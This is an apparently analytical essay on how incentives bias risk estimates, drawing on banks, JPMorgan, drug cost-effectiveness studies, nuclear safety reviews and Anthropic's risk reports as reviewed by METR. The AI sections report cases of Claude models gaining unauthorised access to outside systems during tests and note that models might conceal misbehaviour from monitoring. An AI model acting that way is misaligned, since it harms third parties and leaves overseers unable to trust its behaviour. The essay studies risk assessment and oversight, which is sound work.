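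Comparing estimates for a single firm largely rules out the possibility that the gap arose because banks moved their safer loans to the new system first, and the gap remained when Behn and colleagues also allowed for differences between banks in each year. An unexpected recession does not explain it either, because the pattern held through both the downturn and the recovery. Banks also charged higher interest on the loans with the lower reported risk, whereas banks misled by poor models should have priced those loans as though they were safe. (The interest rates are inferred from other records and cover only a small part of the sample.) Banks with little capital, which had more to gain from low estimates, reported lower figures than others for the same firm. Among banks with the most capital, the shortfall disappeared and even reversed.

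What economists call the winner's curse may explain part of the understatement without anyone distorting an estimate. Suppose three banks honestly put a firm's probability of default at 0.3%, 0.5% and 0.7%. The most optimistic bank offers the best terms and wins the loan, so the supervisor's records contain only the 0.3%. This would affect new loans in particular, which is where Behn and colleagues found most of the problem. Estimates for existing loans did not drop when those loans moved to the new system, but estimates for loans made in the year after the reform understated 2009 defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more than estimates for loans made the year before it. Deliberate understatement could produce the same timing, since a sudden cut to old estimates would have alerted supervisors. The higher interest rates count against the winner's curse, because an honestly optimistic bank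 would charge less. Behn and colleagues do not rule out the winner's curse, and they stress that their paper is not about outright fraud.

*Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) examined loans that several US banks had made jointly. Fifteen large banks reported estimates for the same loans in the same quarter, and the study measured how far each estimate was from the median for that loan. On average, one bank's estimates were 25% below the median and another's were 69% above it. Such differences need not reflect a motive. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, used the same kind of data and linked such disagreement to differences in credit models and private information as well as to incentives.

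What points to a motive is which banks were low. A bank whose capital ratio was one percentage point lower reported default probabilities about 0.07 percentage points lower, where the median estimate was 0.7%. Plosser and Santos considered several other reasons for this:

- Lowering its estimates raises a bank's capital ratio, so causation in that direction would produce the opposite pattern.
- Lack of skill should scatter estimates on both sides of the median instead of pushing them down.
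- Some banks may just be more tolerant of risk, but the link remained when they compared each bank with itself over time.
- A selective bank might join only the loans it considers unusually safe. The link survived an adjustment for how many loans each bank joined, and it also appeared among lead banks, which have other reasons to take part.

The estimates from banks with little capital also explained those banks' own loan prices less well, which suggests that lending staff had information the reported estimates left out. But the study compares banks with one another, not with actual defaults, so we can't tell from it whether the low or high estimates were more accurate. Some of the banks were also still in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet determine how much capital they had to hold.

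The two studies disagree about which borrowers' risk banks have the most reason to understate. Capital requirements rise steeply with the probability of default for safe borrowers and more slowly for risky ones. Behn and colleagues expected and found the most understatement for safe borrowers, where a small cut in the estimated probability saves a lot of capital. Plosser and Santos expected and found the most for risky borrowers, where a bank has to cut the estimate further to save the same amount. The studies use different measures, so both results may be correct. But if an incentive can explain either pattern, finding one of them is weak evidence that the incentive caused it. The comparisons between banks with more and less capital are more persuasive, because there the incentive clearly predicts a difference in only one direction.

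### JPMorgan's new model

In the studies of bank lending, researchers had to infer motives from patterns in the data, but for one episode at JPMorgan Chase there are also emails and recorded telephone calls. According to the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), the bank's Chief Investment Office, which managed its excess deposits, lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives in 2012. The bank controlled such trading partly by limiting its value-at-risk, here an estimate of the daily loss that a portfolio would exceed on about one trading day in twenty. The limit was $95 million for the office and $125 million for the whole bank.

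In December 2011, the manager who oversaw the trades proposed cutting the office's risk-weighted assets, the figure that determines required capital, by $13 billion. He expected $7 billion of that to come from changing risk models, including $0.5 billion from a new value-at-risk model. On 16 January 2012, the trades pushed both the office and the bank as a whole over their value-at-risk limits, and the bank stayed over its limit for four days. Executives temporarily raised the bank's limit to $140 million. Later that month the office switched to the new model, which immediately halved the portfolio's measured risk, and the traders then took larger positions.

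The bank had a serious defence. Work on the new models had begun in 2011, well before the breach, and the staff thought the old model overstated risk. Patrick Hagan, who designed the new model, told investigators that losses had not exceeded the old model's figure on any day in the previous year. An accurate figure would have been exceeded on 12 or 13 days, so this is evidence that the old one was too high. Hagan had also written that he expected his method to give higher results. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded that getting lower numbers was a key motivation, but accepted that this did not necessarily conflict with wanting accurate ones, since the staff believed their trades were safer than the existing models showed.

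The way they introduced the model is harder to defend. Hagan had never designed a value-at-risk model and said he felt rushed. The manager told him to "keep the pressure on our friends" in the groups that reviewed models. JPMorgan's own inquiry found some evidence that the reviewers hurried as a result and may have been more willing to overlook operational flaws. Normally the bank would have run a new model alongside the old one for several months. The new model depended on manual data entry and contained formula errors. In May the bank withdrew it and brought back the old one.

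The office treated an unwelcome result very differently. When another of the bank's models indicated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, the office's chief market risk officer wrote that the numbers looked "like garbage", though he later said he meant that they were unreliable. That figure was close to the eventual loss partly by luck, because the traders changed the portfolio afterwards. But the staff questioned a high number and hurried a low one through, and the counterfactual test is meant to detect this asymmetry. They may have fully believed their case against the old model. Under the definition used here, the change would still be motivated tuning if they would have left the old model alone had it been wrong in the other direction.

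### Cost-effectiveness studies

Health economists often judge a new treatment by its extra cost divided by the extra health it brings. They measure health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health. A treatment that costs $30,000 more than the existing one and adds half a QALY costs $60,000 per QALY. Analysts commonly compare this figure with a round threshold, such as $50,000 per QALY. The calculation often depends on parameters that no trial has measured, such as how long a benefit lasts after the trial ends. Manufacturers pay for many of these cost-effectiveness studies.

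*Bias in Published Cost Effectiveness Studies* (Bell, Urbach et al., 2006) reviewed 494 studies. The odds of a result below $20,000 per quality-adjusted life year (QALY) were about twice as high when industry had funded the study, and the odds of a result below $50,000 or $100,000 were more than three times as high. *Industry Sponsorship Bias in Cost Effectiveness Analysis* (Xie and Zhou, 2022) examined 8,192 studies from a registry, about 30% of them sponsored by industry. The odds of a result below $50,000 were roughly twice as high in the sponsored studies. If half of the other studies reported a result below $50,000, about two-thirds of the sponsored ones would. Among treatments that cost more and worked better than the alternative, the cost per QALY was 33% lower in sponsored studies.

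Small adjustments could produce a shift of that size. If an analyst calculates an estimate by multiplying and dividing four parameters, moving each by 10% in the product's favour lowers the result by 32%.

These studies are less able than the research on banks to separate the effect of incentives on the numbers from real differences in what was assessed. Both adjusted statistically for recorded differences between analyses, but they mostly compared analyses of different treatments. A company has good reason to pay for an analysis when its drug has done well in trials and to skip it when the drug has not. Its published results would then look better than average even if independent economists had chosen every parameter. Companies may also hold back unfavourable analyses, which would bias the published literature even if the numbers in each analysis were left unchanged.

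An excess of results below a threshold also doesn't show that analysts aimed for it. If every sponsored result were a third lower, more of them would fall below any threshold. Evidence of aiming would be a bulge of results just under $50,000 and a gap just above it, which odds ratios can't show. Together, the two reviews show a consistent association between a study's funder and its findings over several decades of research, but they don't show how much of it comes from the choice of parameters.

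### The conditions for tuning, and whether AI meets them

In all these cases, someone with a stake in the result supplied the inputs or chose the model. The same is true in AI when a company assesses its own product. It is less true when an outside group such as SaferAI builds the model, but outside groups can also have a stake in the result and may depend on developers for information about an AI system.

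The people involved also knew what a lower number would gain them. JPMorgan's traders faced a fixed limit, but under the German rules any reduction in a default estimate, however small, reduced the capital a bank had to hold. This condition holds only partly in AI, where companies mostly tie their decisions to capability thresholds rather than modelled estimates of harm, so there is not yet much to gain from lowering such an estimate. That could change quickly if a regulator made approval depend on one. Unbiased estimates made before then would offer little reassurance about later ones. In the German study, the same banks' estimates showed no such downward bias on loans where the estimates did not affect capital.

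Errors usually surfaced late. Twenty-four safe flights were weak evidence about a 1% risk, defaults are rare in any one year, and few people ever check a forecast of a drug's lifetime benefits. At JPMorgan, though, the market exposed the losses within months, and that prospect did not stop anyone, so pressure can distort risk numbers even when feedback is fast. Feedback on AI risks would vary. For misuse, researchers can count ransomware payments every year, though it is hard to work out how many are due to AI. For catastrophic loss of control, there is no record of past events to check against, and after the first one it might be too late to learn.

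Almost all the distortion in these cases made risk look smaller or a product look better. That is partly because governments set up commissions after disasters, not when a rocket turns out to be safer than its engineers said. Kroll and colleagues, who argue that organisations often underestimate risk systematically, draw on disasters such as Challenger and the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. Such a selection would contain few overestimates even if they were common. The cases are good evidence about firms and agencies that gain from a low number, but very weak evidence about campaigners or researchers who gain from a high one.

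The biggest difference between AI and banking is that tuning would be harder to detect in AI. Researchers could find a gap of about 25% between banks' estimates because several banks had assessed the same borrowers, the data covered many thousands of loans, and the estimates could eventually be checked against defaults. Supervisors can also arrange such comparisons, as the UK's Financial Services Authority did with a hypothetical set of loans. In AI, the developer often has the best access to the system, and honest experts differ far more than banks do. Suppose experts' estimates of a parameter are typically off by a factor of two. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 25% difference between experts with a stake and experts without one, a researcher would need about 90 independent experts in each group. SaferAI's cyber study had nine experts in total. Yet lowering each of nine multiplied parameters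 by 25% would reduce the modelled risk by a factor of 13.

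## Risk judgments inside AI companies

Banks estimate default risk as a number, which researchers can later compare with what borrowers did. AI companies mostly describe catastrophic risk in words such as "low". Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that the companies do not make structured, standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Evidence about motivated tuning inside these companies therefore comes from a few cases where a company explained how it reached a rating and outsiders checked the explanation.

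The best-documented cases concern Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. One reason is that Anthropic publishes long risk reports and gives reviewers material to criticise. Critics would find less to fault in a company that published less, so these cases do not show how Anthropic compares with its competitors.

### A survey of sixteen employees

The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the risk that a model could automate research and development, especially in AI itself. Automated AI research could greatly speed up AI progress and make many other dangers arrive sooner. Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from such automation "very low" for Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model. It argued that Opus 4.6 could not replace even an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, so it was far from automating the work of whole research teams.

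Anthropic's automated tests no longer gave this argument much support. The designer of one set of research tasks had judged that a score below 0.6 would rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613, so the test could no longer rule out equivalence, though it didn't establish it either. On another set, the model scored at or near the measurable maximum on most tasks. Anthropic published both results and acknowledged that the capability was harder to rule out than for earlier models. The rating now rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.

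The main question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and surrounding software. Eleven people chose the lowest available answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", and five gave other answers. Anthropic then sent direct messages only to those five. It concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

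METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the survey and identified the width of that lowest option as one of the most serious flaws (*Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). If all 16 people had put the chance that the model met the threshold at 40%, they would all have ticked that option, and Anthropic could still have reported that none of them thought the model met it. If the chance of a catastrophe given such a model were 5%, the overall risk would be 2% based on an estimate of 40% and 0.05% based on an estimate of 1%, yet the survey answers would be the same. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people write any percentage.

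METR classed the selective follow-up as a minor issue. It thought employees might feel more pressure to imply low risk in a conversation than in a survey. It saw only summaries of the conversations, but had no reason to expect that anyone had been put under strong pressure.

The follow-up would have been one-sided even without any pressure, just as it is one-sided to question only the estimates that are too high. If five people could misread the threshold as easier to meet than it was, some of the other eleven could have misread it as harder. If two of them had, messaging everyone might have moved two answers above 50%, and Anthropic could not have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold.

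One of the five participants never answered the question directly, even after the follow-up. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" but still reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. In its original review, METR (2026) called this a significant issue because Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR dropped the objection from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the wording.

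The survey's wording may also have nudged people towards a low answer. Its title referred to ASL-4, the next tier in Anthropic's system of AI safety levels, and its first sentence described staff's answers as a main input on "ruling out or in" that level. That sentence was neutral, but the heading over the main question suggested a low answer by referring to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this could anchor people towards understating what the model could do. It also considered 16 responses a small sample. Its own trials of AI's effect on programmers had made it doubt that people judge such effects accurately, though inaccurate judgments could err in either direction.

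The choice of respondents is harder to assess. Anthropic included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles to make the group more representative. Earlier surveys had concentrated on heavy users, who gave higher estimates of how much the models raised their productivity. A representative group is right for measuring the average effect on staff, but the main question was what the model could do after three months of improvements, and heavy users are probably better placed to answer that. METR was especially sceptical of judgments about a model's upper limits from people who had spent little time with it.

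METR nevertheless agreed with the "very low" rating, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and months of public use without credible reports that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. Material that Anthropic shared privately also pointed towards lower risk. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. As far as METR could tell, the survey's faults did not make the rating wrong, but they would have made a wrong rating hard to notice.

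### How the August report reached "low"

In the August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), which covers its models as of 15 July, Anthropic made a more formal argument about misalignment, where a model acts on goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic considered eight ways such a model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as undermining safety research or distorting government decisions. It argued separately that the risks from other routes and from deliberately engineered misalignment were low.

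For the eight routes, it divided misalignment into three kinds. Known misalignment is behaviour that staff have already observed. Unknown pervasive misalignment would be severe and would affect a model across a wide range of situations, while unknown context-dependent misalignment would be severe but appear only in particular ones. The risk is the sum over the three kinds:

risk = p₁h₁u₁ + p₂h₂u₂ + p₃h₃u₃

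Here p is the probability that the misalignment exists, h is the harm it would do if nothing stopped it, and u is the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. The structure resembles that of SaferAI's cyber models, but Anthropic expressed the values in words instead of numbers.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm | Unmitigated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
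| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low, for probability and harm together | (see left) | Low |

Readers cannot multiply these words with any confidence. For known misalignment, if "high" means 90% and "low" means 10%, the product is about 1% of the worst possible harm. If "low" means 1%, the product is about 0.01%. Readers also cannot work out a tipping value, because there is no number to vary. Words do have the advantage that nobody can reduce a "low" by 10%, but an assessor can still choose "low" over "somewhat low", and an outsider would struggle to show that the choice was wrong.

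Combining the words takes judgment too. Anthropic rated unknown pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" on the basis of four arguments, two of which supported only "unlikely" and two only "somewhat unlikely". Several weaker arguments can justify a stronger conclusion in this way. Suppose a sceptic starts at 50%, and each stronger argument alone would lower this to 15% and each weaker one to 30%. If the arguments are independent, the sceptic can multiply the odds, which gives a probability of about 0.6%.

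But the four arguments are probably not independent. Much of Anthropic's case assumes that its models are unlikely to be able to misbehave without its checks detecting it. If there is a 10% chance that this assumption is false, and the four arguments are worthless in that case, the probability is about 5.5%, nearly ten times as high. The first limitation Anthropic lists is that its models may be better at concealment than it believes.

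Anthropic did not use the formula to set the overall rating, which it raised from "very low" to "low" while acknowledging that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) also describes growing uncertainty about autonomous systems.

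There are good reasons to make this kind of adjustment. A formula can't include a route to harm that its builders missed, and a surprising incident is a reason to trust the whole formula less. But when the final rating depends on a judgment made outside the formula, a reviewer can't determine whether the rating is right by checking every factor. Anthropic used such a judgment to raise the rating in August, and it or any other company could use one to lower a rating.

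Even the direction of a change can be unclear when ratings are words. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary from a cybersecurity angle, describes the rating for automated R&D as staying at "low". In February, Anthropic had written "very low" in its summary table but "low" in one passage of the automated R&D section, so whether the rating rose depends on which February rating is used for comparison.

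### Same rating, different reasons

METR reviewed the misalignment argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

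METR reached "low" mostly because the models' limited capabilities limit the harm they could do, whereas Anthropic also relied heavily on a low probability of misalignment and a low unmitigated share. Their agreement on the result is therefore weak evidence that the factors are right. Two people can both estimate a product at 1%, one from 10% × 10% and the other from 1% × 100%, and they will disagree as soon as one of the factors changes. Capabilities are the factor most likely to change, because Anthropic is working to increase them.

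The November review covered automated R&D, and METR had much more access to internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. In the companion *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR explains that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it. Anthropic redacted the most important parts of most of this evidence. Honest people can be expected to disagree when data is ambiguous, but this is also when a preference for one answer can most easily influence their judgment.

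By its August report, Anthropic had meanwhile updated its thresholds for two capabilities, automating AI R&D and developing novel biological and chemical weapons. In February it had described the R&D capability as the power to "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams. In August the test was whether AI had doubled the rate of progress from before AI assistance. Anthropic believed its research had become significantly faster but not twice as fast.

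When a threshold changes between two assessments, readers should ask whether the new wording favours the company. Here it probably doesn't. A doubling is a quantity, whereas "dramatically accelerate" could mean almost anything, and a doubling seems easier to reach than full automation. METR had also objected in its first review that ruling out full automation was not enough. If AI systems carried out all the experiments and people only set the direction, progress could still speed up enormously. A threshold based on speed addresses that objection, though the objection may not have prompted the change.

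The new threshold still leaves a lot to judgment. The median estimate in the February survey was that Opus 4.6 had raised productivity by 100%, but doubling productivity doesn't necessarily double the speed of progress. Suppose staff work twice as fast on tasks that used to take up 60% of a project's time, and the other 40% was spent waiting for experiments to run. The project then takes 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 of its former time, so progress is about 1.4 times as fast. If waiting took up only 10%, progress would be about 1.8 times as fast. Whoever estimates the waiting share can therefore move the result much closer to the threshold or further from it.

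### Decisions that went against the companies' interests

Several decisions by Anthropic and OpenAI are difficult to explain if a wish for low ratings always prevails. The clearest example is that Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" even though it thought it could have defended the old one. But the change may have had few consequences for the company. In February, Anthropic had said that risks were "low" for each of its priority threats, and had cited this as a reason its continued development and deployment passed a cost-benefit test. By that reasoning, a move from "very low" to "low" changes no decision. A rise to "moderate" would have been much stronger evidence that the wish for low ratings doesn't always prevail. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz makes a related complaint, that Anthropic concedes objections in the August report without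 changing its conclusions.

Anthropic uses classifiers, automated filters that screen conversations, to stop people from getting help with biological weapons. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that these filters were off for contractors' exchanges for 11 months. In February, Anthropic had rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible" and had listed the filters among its main protections. After finding the gap, it revised the February rating for the worse.

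If nobody at Anthropic knew about the gap in February, the original rating was wrong on this point by mistake, not because someone had tuned it. The company's later report shows that it was willing to disclose an error that had made the risk look too low, but not whether anyone had looked for such errors as hard as they would have looked for ones that made the risk look too high.

Anthropic also kept searching for incidents after it had found some. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests that were accidentally connected to the internet. Anthropic disclosed three of them on 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, then widened the search to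 about 481 million and found no others as serious. Someone who wanted a low count would have stopped after the first search. The fourth case also shows the value of an outsider's request, because the first search had missed it.

An older decision is stronger evidence, because Anthropic could have cited a measured number to avoid stricter safeguards and did not. In a trial described in the February report, people drafted plans for acquiring biological weapons. Those helped by Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%, plus or minus 13 points, and those who had only the internet scored 25%. The uplift was therefore about 2.5 times, below the 2.8 times that Anthropic had set as its threshold for stricter safeguards. Anthropic applied them anyway, because it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for them. The margin of error supports that choice, since a score of 76% would have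 meant an uplift of about three times, which is above the threshold.

According to Cotra, OpenAI and Anthropic also reported slowing down reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, to improve safety after a wave of misalignment incidents.

Slowing training can put a company behind its competitors, so this is better evidence than a revised adjective. It is still limited evidence about risk models, because the companies were reacting to incidents that had already happened, which is probably easier than accepting an unwelcome estimate of something that has not. Outsiders also usually hear about the precautions that a company announces, but not about borderline results that its staff found reasons to count as passes.

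### What the companies stand to gain or lose

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that includes deals for $500 billion of computing power. Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, and a finding that its models posed a serious risk of catastrophe would have been unwelcome to investors. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, replied to Calvin with a list of safety measures that had cost the company money, such as strict biological filters and a delay to its Mythos model. Both lists can be accurate, because a company can make visible, expensive sacrifices and still lean towards the convenient answer in a judgment that few people will examine.

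Calvin also objected that the current version of Anthropic's safety policy drops the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. The change reduces one incentive to tune the ratings, because a high rating no longer forces the company to stop. It also makes a low rating less informative, because a high one would have constrained the company less.

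Legal incentives push risk ratings in both directions. A high rating may attract regulators, but a published low rating could be used as evidence against the company if something went wrong, and securities law penalises misleading statements to investors. Anthropic says its risk reports may serve some regulatory requirements but do not fully satisfy them. It uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain sense and addresses the definition in SB 53, California's frontier AI transparency law, in separate documents.

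Some incentives favour a higher rating. After public reports that Claude models had broken into real systems, "very low" might have looked complacent, and "low" was easier to defend. Evidence that a model is speeding up research also helps market the model. Amodei was among the industry leaders who called for a slower pace of AI development, which is easier to argue for if the risk looks real. These incentives don't show that Anthropic raised its rating for effect, just as the share sale doesn't show that it kept a rating low. METR also has an incentive to find faults, because doing so makes the value of outside reviewers more obvious.

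### Inferring a motive from the survey

Of these cases, the February survey is the closest to the pattern that motivated tuning would produce. Five choices in it made a low finding more likely: the wide lowest option, the selective follow-up, the treatment of the missing answer, the wording and the move away from heavy users. If each choice had been equally likely to favor a low or a high finding, all five would favor a low one about 3% of the time.

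That calculation is unfair to Anthropic, though. The list comes largely from a review of whether the evidence supported "very low", so the reviewers had reason to focus on choices that understated risk. At least two choices worked in the other direction: Anthropic asked about an entry-level researcher, a much lower bar than automating whole teams, and it allowed for three months of improvements to the model's tools. If each choice were equally likely to go either way, five or more out of seven would understate risk about 23% of the time. The choices also weren't independent, since the same few people probably made most of them within a short period.

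An ordinary explanation also fits, which is that staff already believed the model fell well short of a researcher. They would then naturally write a question about what it lacked and assume that a surprising answer came from a misunderstanding. They might have done the same for a competitor's model. The counterfactual test is whether Anthropic would have messaged five people who gave surprisingly low answers if the other eleven had said that the model met the threshold. Nobody outside the company can know, and the staff involved may not know either.

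METR's three reviews allow a comparison between assessors with different stakes, like the one between banks that lent to the same firm. Each time, METR accepted the low overall rating but thought the evidence or the margin of safety was weaker than Anthropic did. This is some sign that Anthropic's judgments lean toward lower risk, but it is a reviewer's job to look for weaknesses, and there are only three reviews, all of one company by one organisation. Anthropic and METR also both rated the risk "low", so nobody can measure the difference between their ratings the way researchers could with the banks' numbers.

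## Structured elicitation, step by step

Anthropic followed up only the five survey answers above the lowest option. A protocol written beforehand could have prevented this by requiring staff to follow up every answer or none. Structured elicitation is expert elicitation under such a protocol, which sets whom the analysts ask, how they ask, and how they combine the answers. US nuclear regulators developed much of the practice, partly because a risk study they had praised turned out to be much less certain than it looked.

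### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission began a study of reactor accidents to help Congress decide whether to extend or change the Price-Anderson Act, which limits the nuclear industry's liability. Its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published the final version in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400). The team used fault trees and event trees to estimate how often a reactor core would melt and how much harm would follow. No such accident had happened at a commercial reactor, so they worked from the failure rates of components and used judgment where they had no data. In its press release, the NRC said that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities.

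After a complaint from Congress, the NRC appointed seven reviewers, including past critics and defenders of the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged the study honest and its basic method sound. They could not tell whether its accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that it understated the uncertainty, which it put at a factor of five.

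Lewis and colleagues were especially critical of a calculation about control rods, which shut a reactor down. The study's team needed the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail, given that a single rod fails with a probability of about 1 in 10,000. If rods fail independently, the answer is one in a trillion. If the other two also fail in 1% of the cases where one fails, it is one in a million. The team took the geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product), which is one in a billion. An ordinary average would have given about one in two million, or 500 times as much. Lewis and colleagues thought the lower figure absurd, saw no good reason for the geometric mean, and wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind".

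Lewis and colleagues did not accuse the team of choosing the geometric mean because of the answer it gave, and some other choices made the risk look larger. Regulators' habit of assuming the worst had influenced the values of uncertain parameters throughout the study. The team had also "smoothed" its results by adding to each category of radioactive release 10% of the probability of the categories on either side, which raised the total risk. Lewis and colleagues called this plain wrong and said it would have caused an outcry if it had lowered the estimate. They were applying the counterfactual test to the study's critics, who had let an error pass because it went in the cautious direction.

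The reviewers did not object to subjective probabilities as such. They pointed out that racetrack odds are subjective too, and match the results remarkably well over time. But they wanted the study to identify its judgments clearly, and they found many of its calculations almost impossible to follow. The study team had also ignored or evaded some good criticisms of its draft.

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said that it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable. The policy statement that NRC chairman Hendrie (1979) sent to Congress reports Lewis's view that the summary had been written to tell the public that reactors were safe. A wish for a particular answer can therefore also influence a summary, even if every parameter behind it was estimated honestly.

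The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which electricity companies fund, disagreed about the numbers. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the study probably overstated the risk and, at worst, understated it by a factor of less than four. EPRI had a stake in that answer, but the reviewers had not shown that the central estimates were too low. The study's ranking of dangers proved more reliable than its estimates of total risk. It had identified small leaks and human error as important contributors to risk, and Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this. Two months after the NRC's statement, a stuck valve and operators' mistakes led to a partial core melt at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania.

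### From expert panels to the SSHAC guidelines

The NRC's next large reactor study, NUREG-1150, covered five plants. Critics faulted the first draft, in 1987, for its informal use of judgment. In response, the analysts set up formal panels of specialists for questions that data and computer codes could not settle, such as how well a containment building would withstand a melting core. They trained the specialists to give probabilities, had them discuss the evidence as a group, interviewed them separately and averaged their answers with equal weights. The NRC expected to base policy on the results, so it then had the 1989 draft peer reviewed.

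However, formal panels did not guarantee agreement. In the 1980s the US Geological Survey advised that an earthquake like the one in Charleston in 1886 might occur elsewhere along the eastern seaboard. According to the National Academies, this prompted two studies of the earthquake hazard at nuclear sites east of the Rocky Mountains. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory did one for the NRC, and EPRI did the other for the electricity companies. The results differed considerably, and Livermore's estimates were generally higher.

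The regulator's study thus gave the higher hazard and the industry's study the lower one, as one would expect from their sponsors' interests. But a single pair of studies can't show that those interests were the cause, and the methods also differed. For example, EPRI organised its experts into teams, while Livermore asked them individually. The NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI jointly paid for a committee to sort out the disagreement. The committee concluded in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) that such differences came mainly from procedure and not from the science. This does not rule out motivated tuning, which can work through the choice of procedure, but a common procedure should remove much of the disagreement whatever caused it.

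The procedure is named after the committee, the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC). The current version is in the NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018). In the first phase, evaluation, a team examines all the data, models and methods that other specialists have proposed. In the second, integration, the same team builds a distribution that covers the best estimate, the spread around it and the outer limits of what is technically defensible.

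The guidelines distinguish these evaluators from two other kinds of expert. A resource expert presents data without arguing for any conclusion, and a proponent expert argues for a particular model and answers challenges to it. People with strong views can therefore influence the team openly, but they have no vote on the weights. A team member may act as a proponent temporarily, but must say so and then return to being impartial, even about their own model.

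A panel of participatory peer reviewers follows the study from the start, so that the team can fix problems before it finishes the model. At the end, the panel writes a letter stating whether the team followed the procedure and justified its technical decisions. There are four levels of study:

| Level | Who builds the model | Contact with outside experts | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About two people | Little or none | About two |
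| 2 | A small team | Individual interviews or correspondence | Two or more |
| 3 | Teams of five or more, each agreeing on one model | Workshops | Four to seven |
| 4 | Five to ten experts or several small teams, each with its own model, which a facilitator combines | Workshops | Four to seven |

The NRC treats Levels 3 and 4 as providing equal assurance. It acknowledges that no quantitative test can prove that a team has captured the full range of defensible views. Reviewers judge whether the team has given adequate reasons for its choices, not whether they would have made the same ones. A team whose choices all lean one way could therefore pass if it defended each one well.

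One rule is meant to stop experts from tuning their numbers when they know what result those numbers will produce. If a company has already chosen a reactor design that can withstand a certain amount of shaking, evaluators who see the calculated hazard partway through the study may steer towards the design limit. The NRC therefore considers it very important that they do not see it. They still need to know which assumptions matter most, so the guidelines suggest showing early results on a relative scale, with the shaking in a base case set to 1. The evaluators can then see that one assumption raises the hazard by 30% without learning whether the total exceeds the limit. Hiding the total is easier with an earthquake model, which may combine hundreds of branches, than with the ransomware model, which has only four numbers. Even for earthquakes, the evaluators may know the results of older studies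 of the same site.

The guidelines are weaker on biases that people do not notice. They describe motivational bias as a deliberate attempt to affect the outcome, and say that the most effective remedy for unintentional biases is to make experts aware of them. The experiment by Lord and colleagues gives reason to doubt this, because asking people to be fair helped less than asking them to imagine the opposite result. The guidelines' requirement that experts defend their models against challenge seems more promising.

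### Delphi, SHELF and IDEA

Most risk modellers can't afford a SSHAC study, but several smaller protocols exist. Baret, Révai and colleagues compared them for an OECD project. They distinguish behavioural aggregation, in which experts talk until they agree, from mathematical aggregation, in which an analyst averages the experts' separate answers.

In the Delphi method, experts answer a survey anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then answer again, which can continue for several rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior or forceful person to dominate. In the classical version the experts never meet, so they may misunderstand a question in different ways without finding out.

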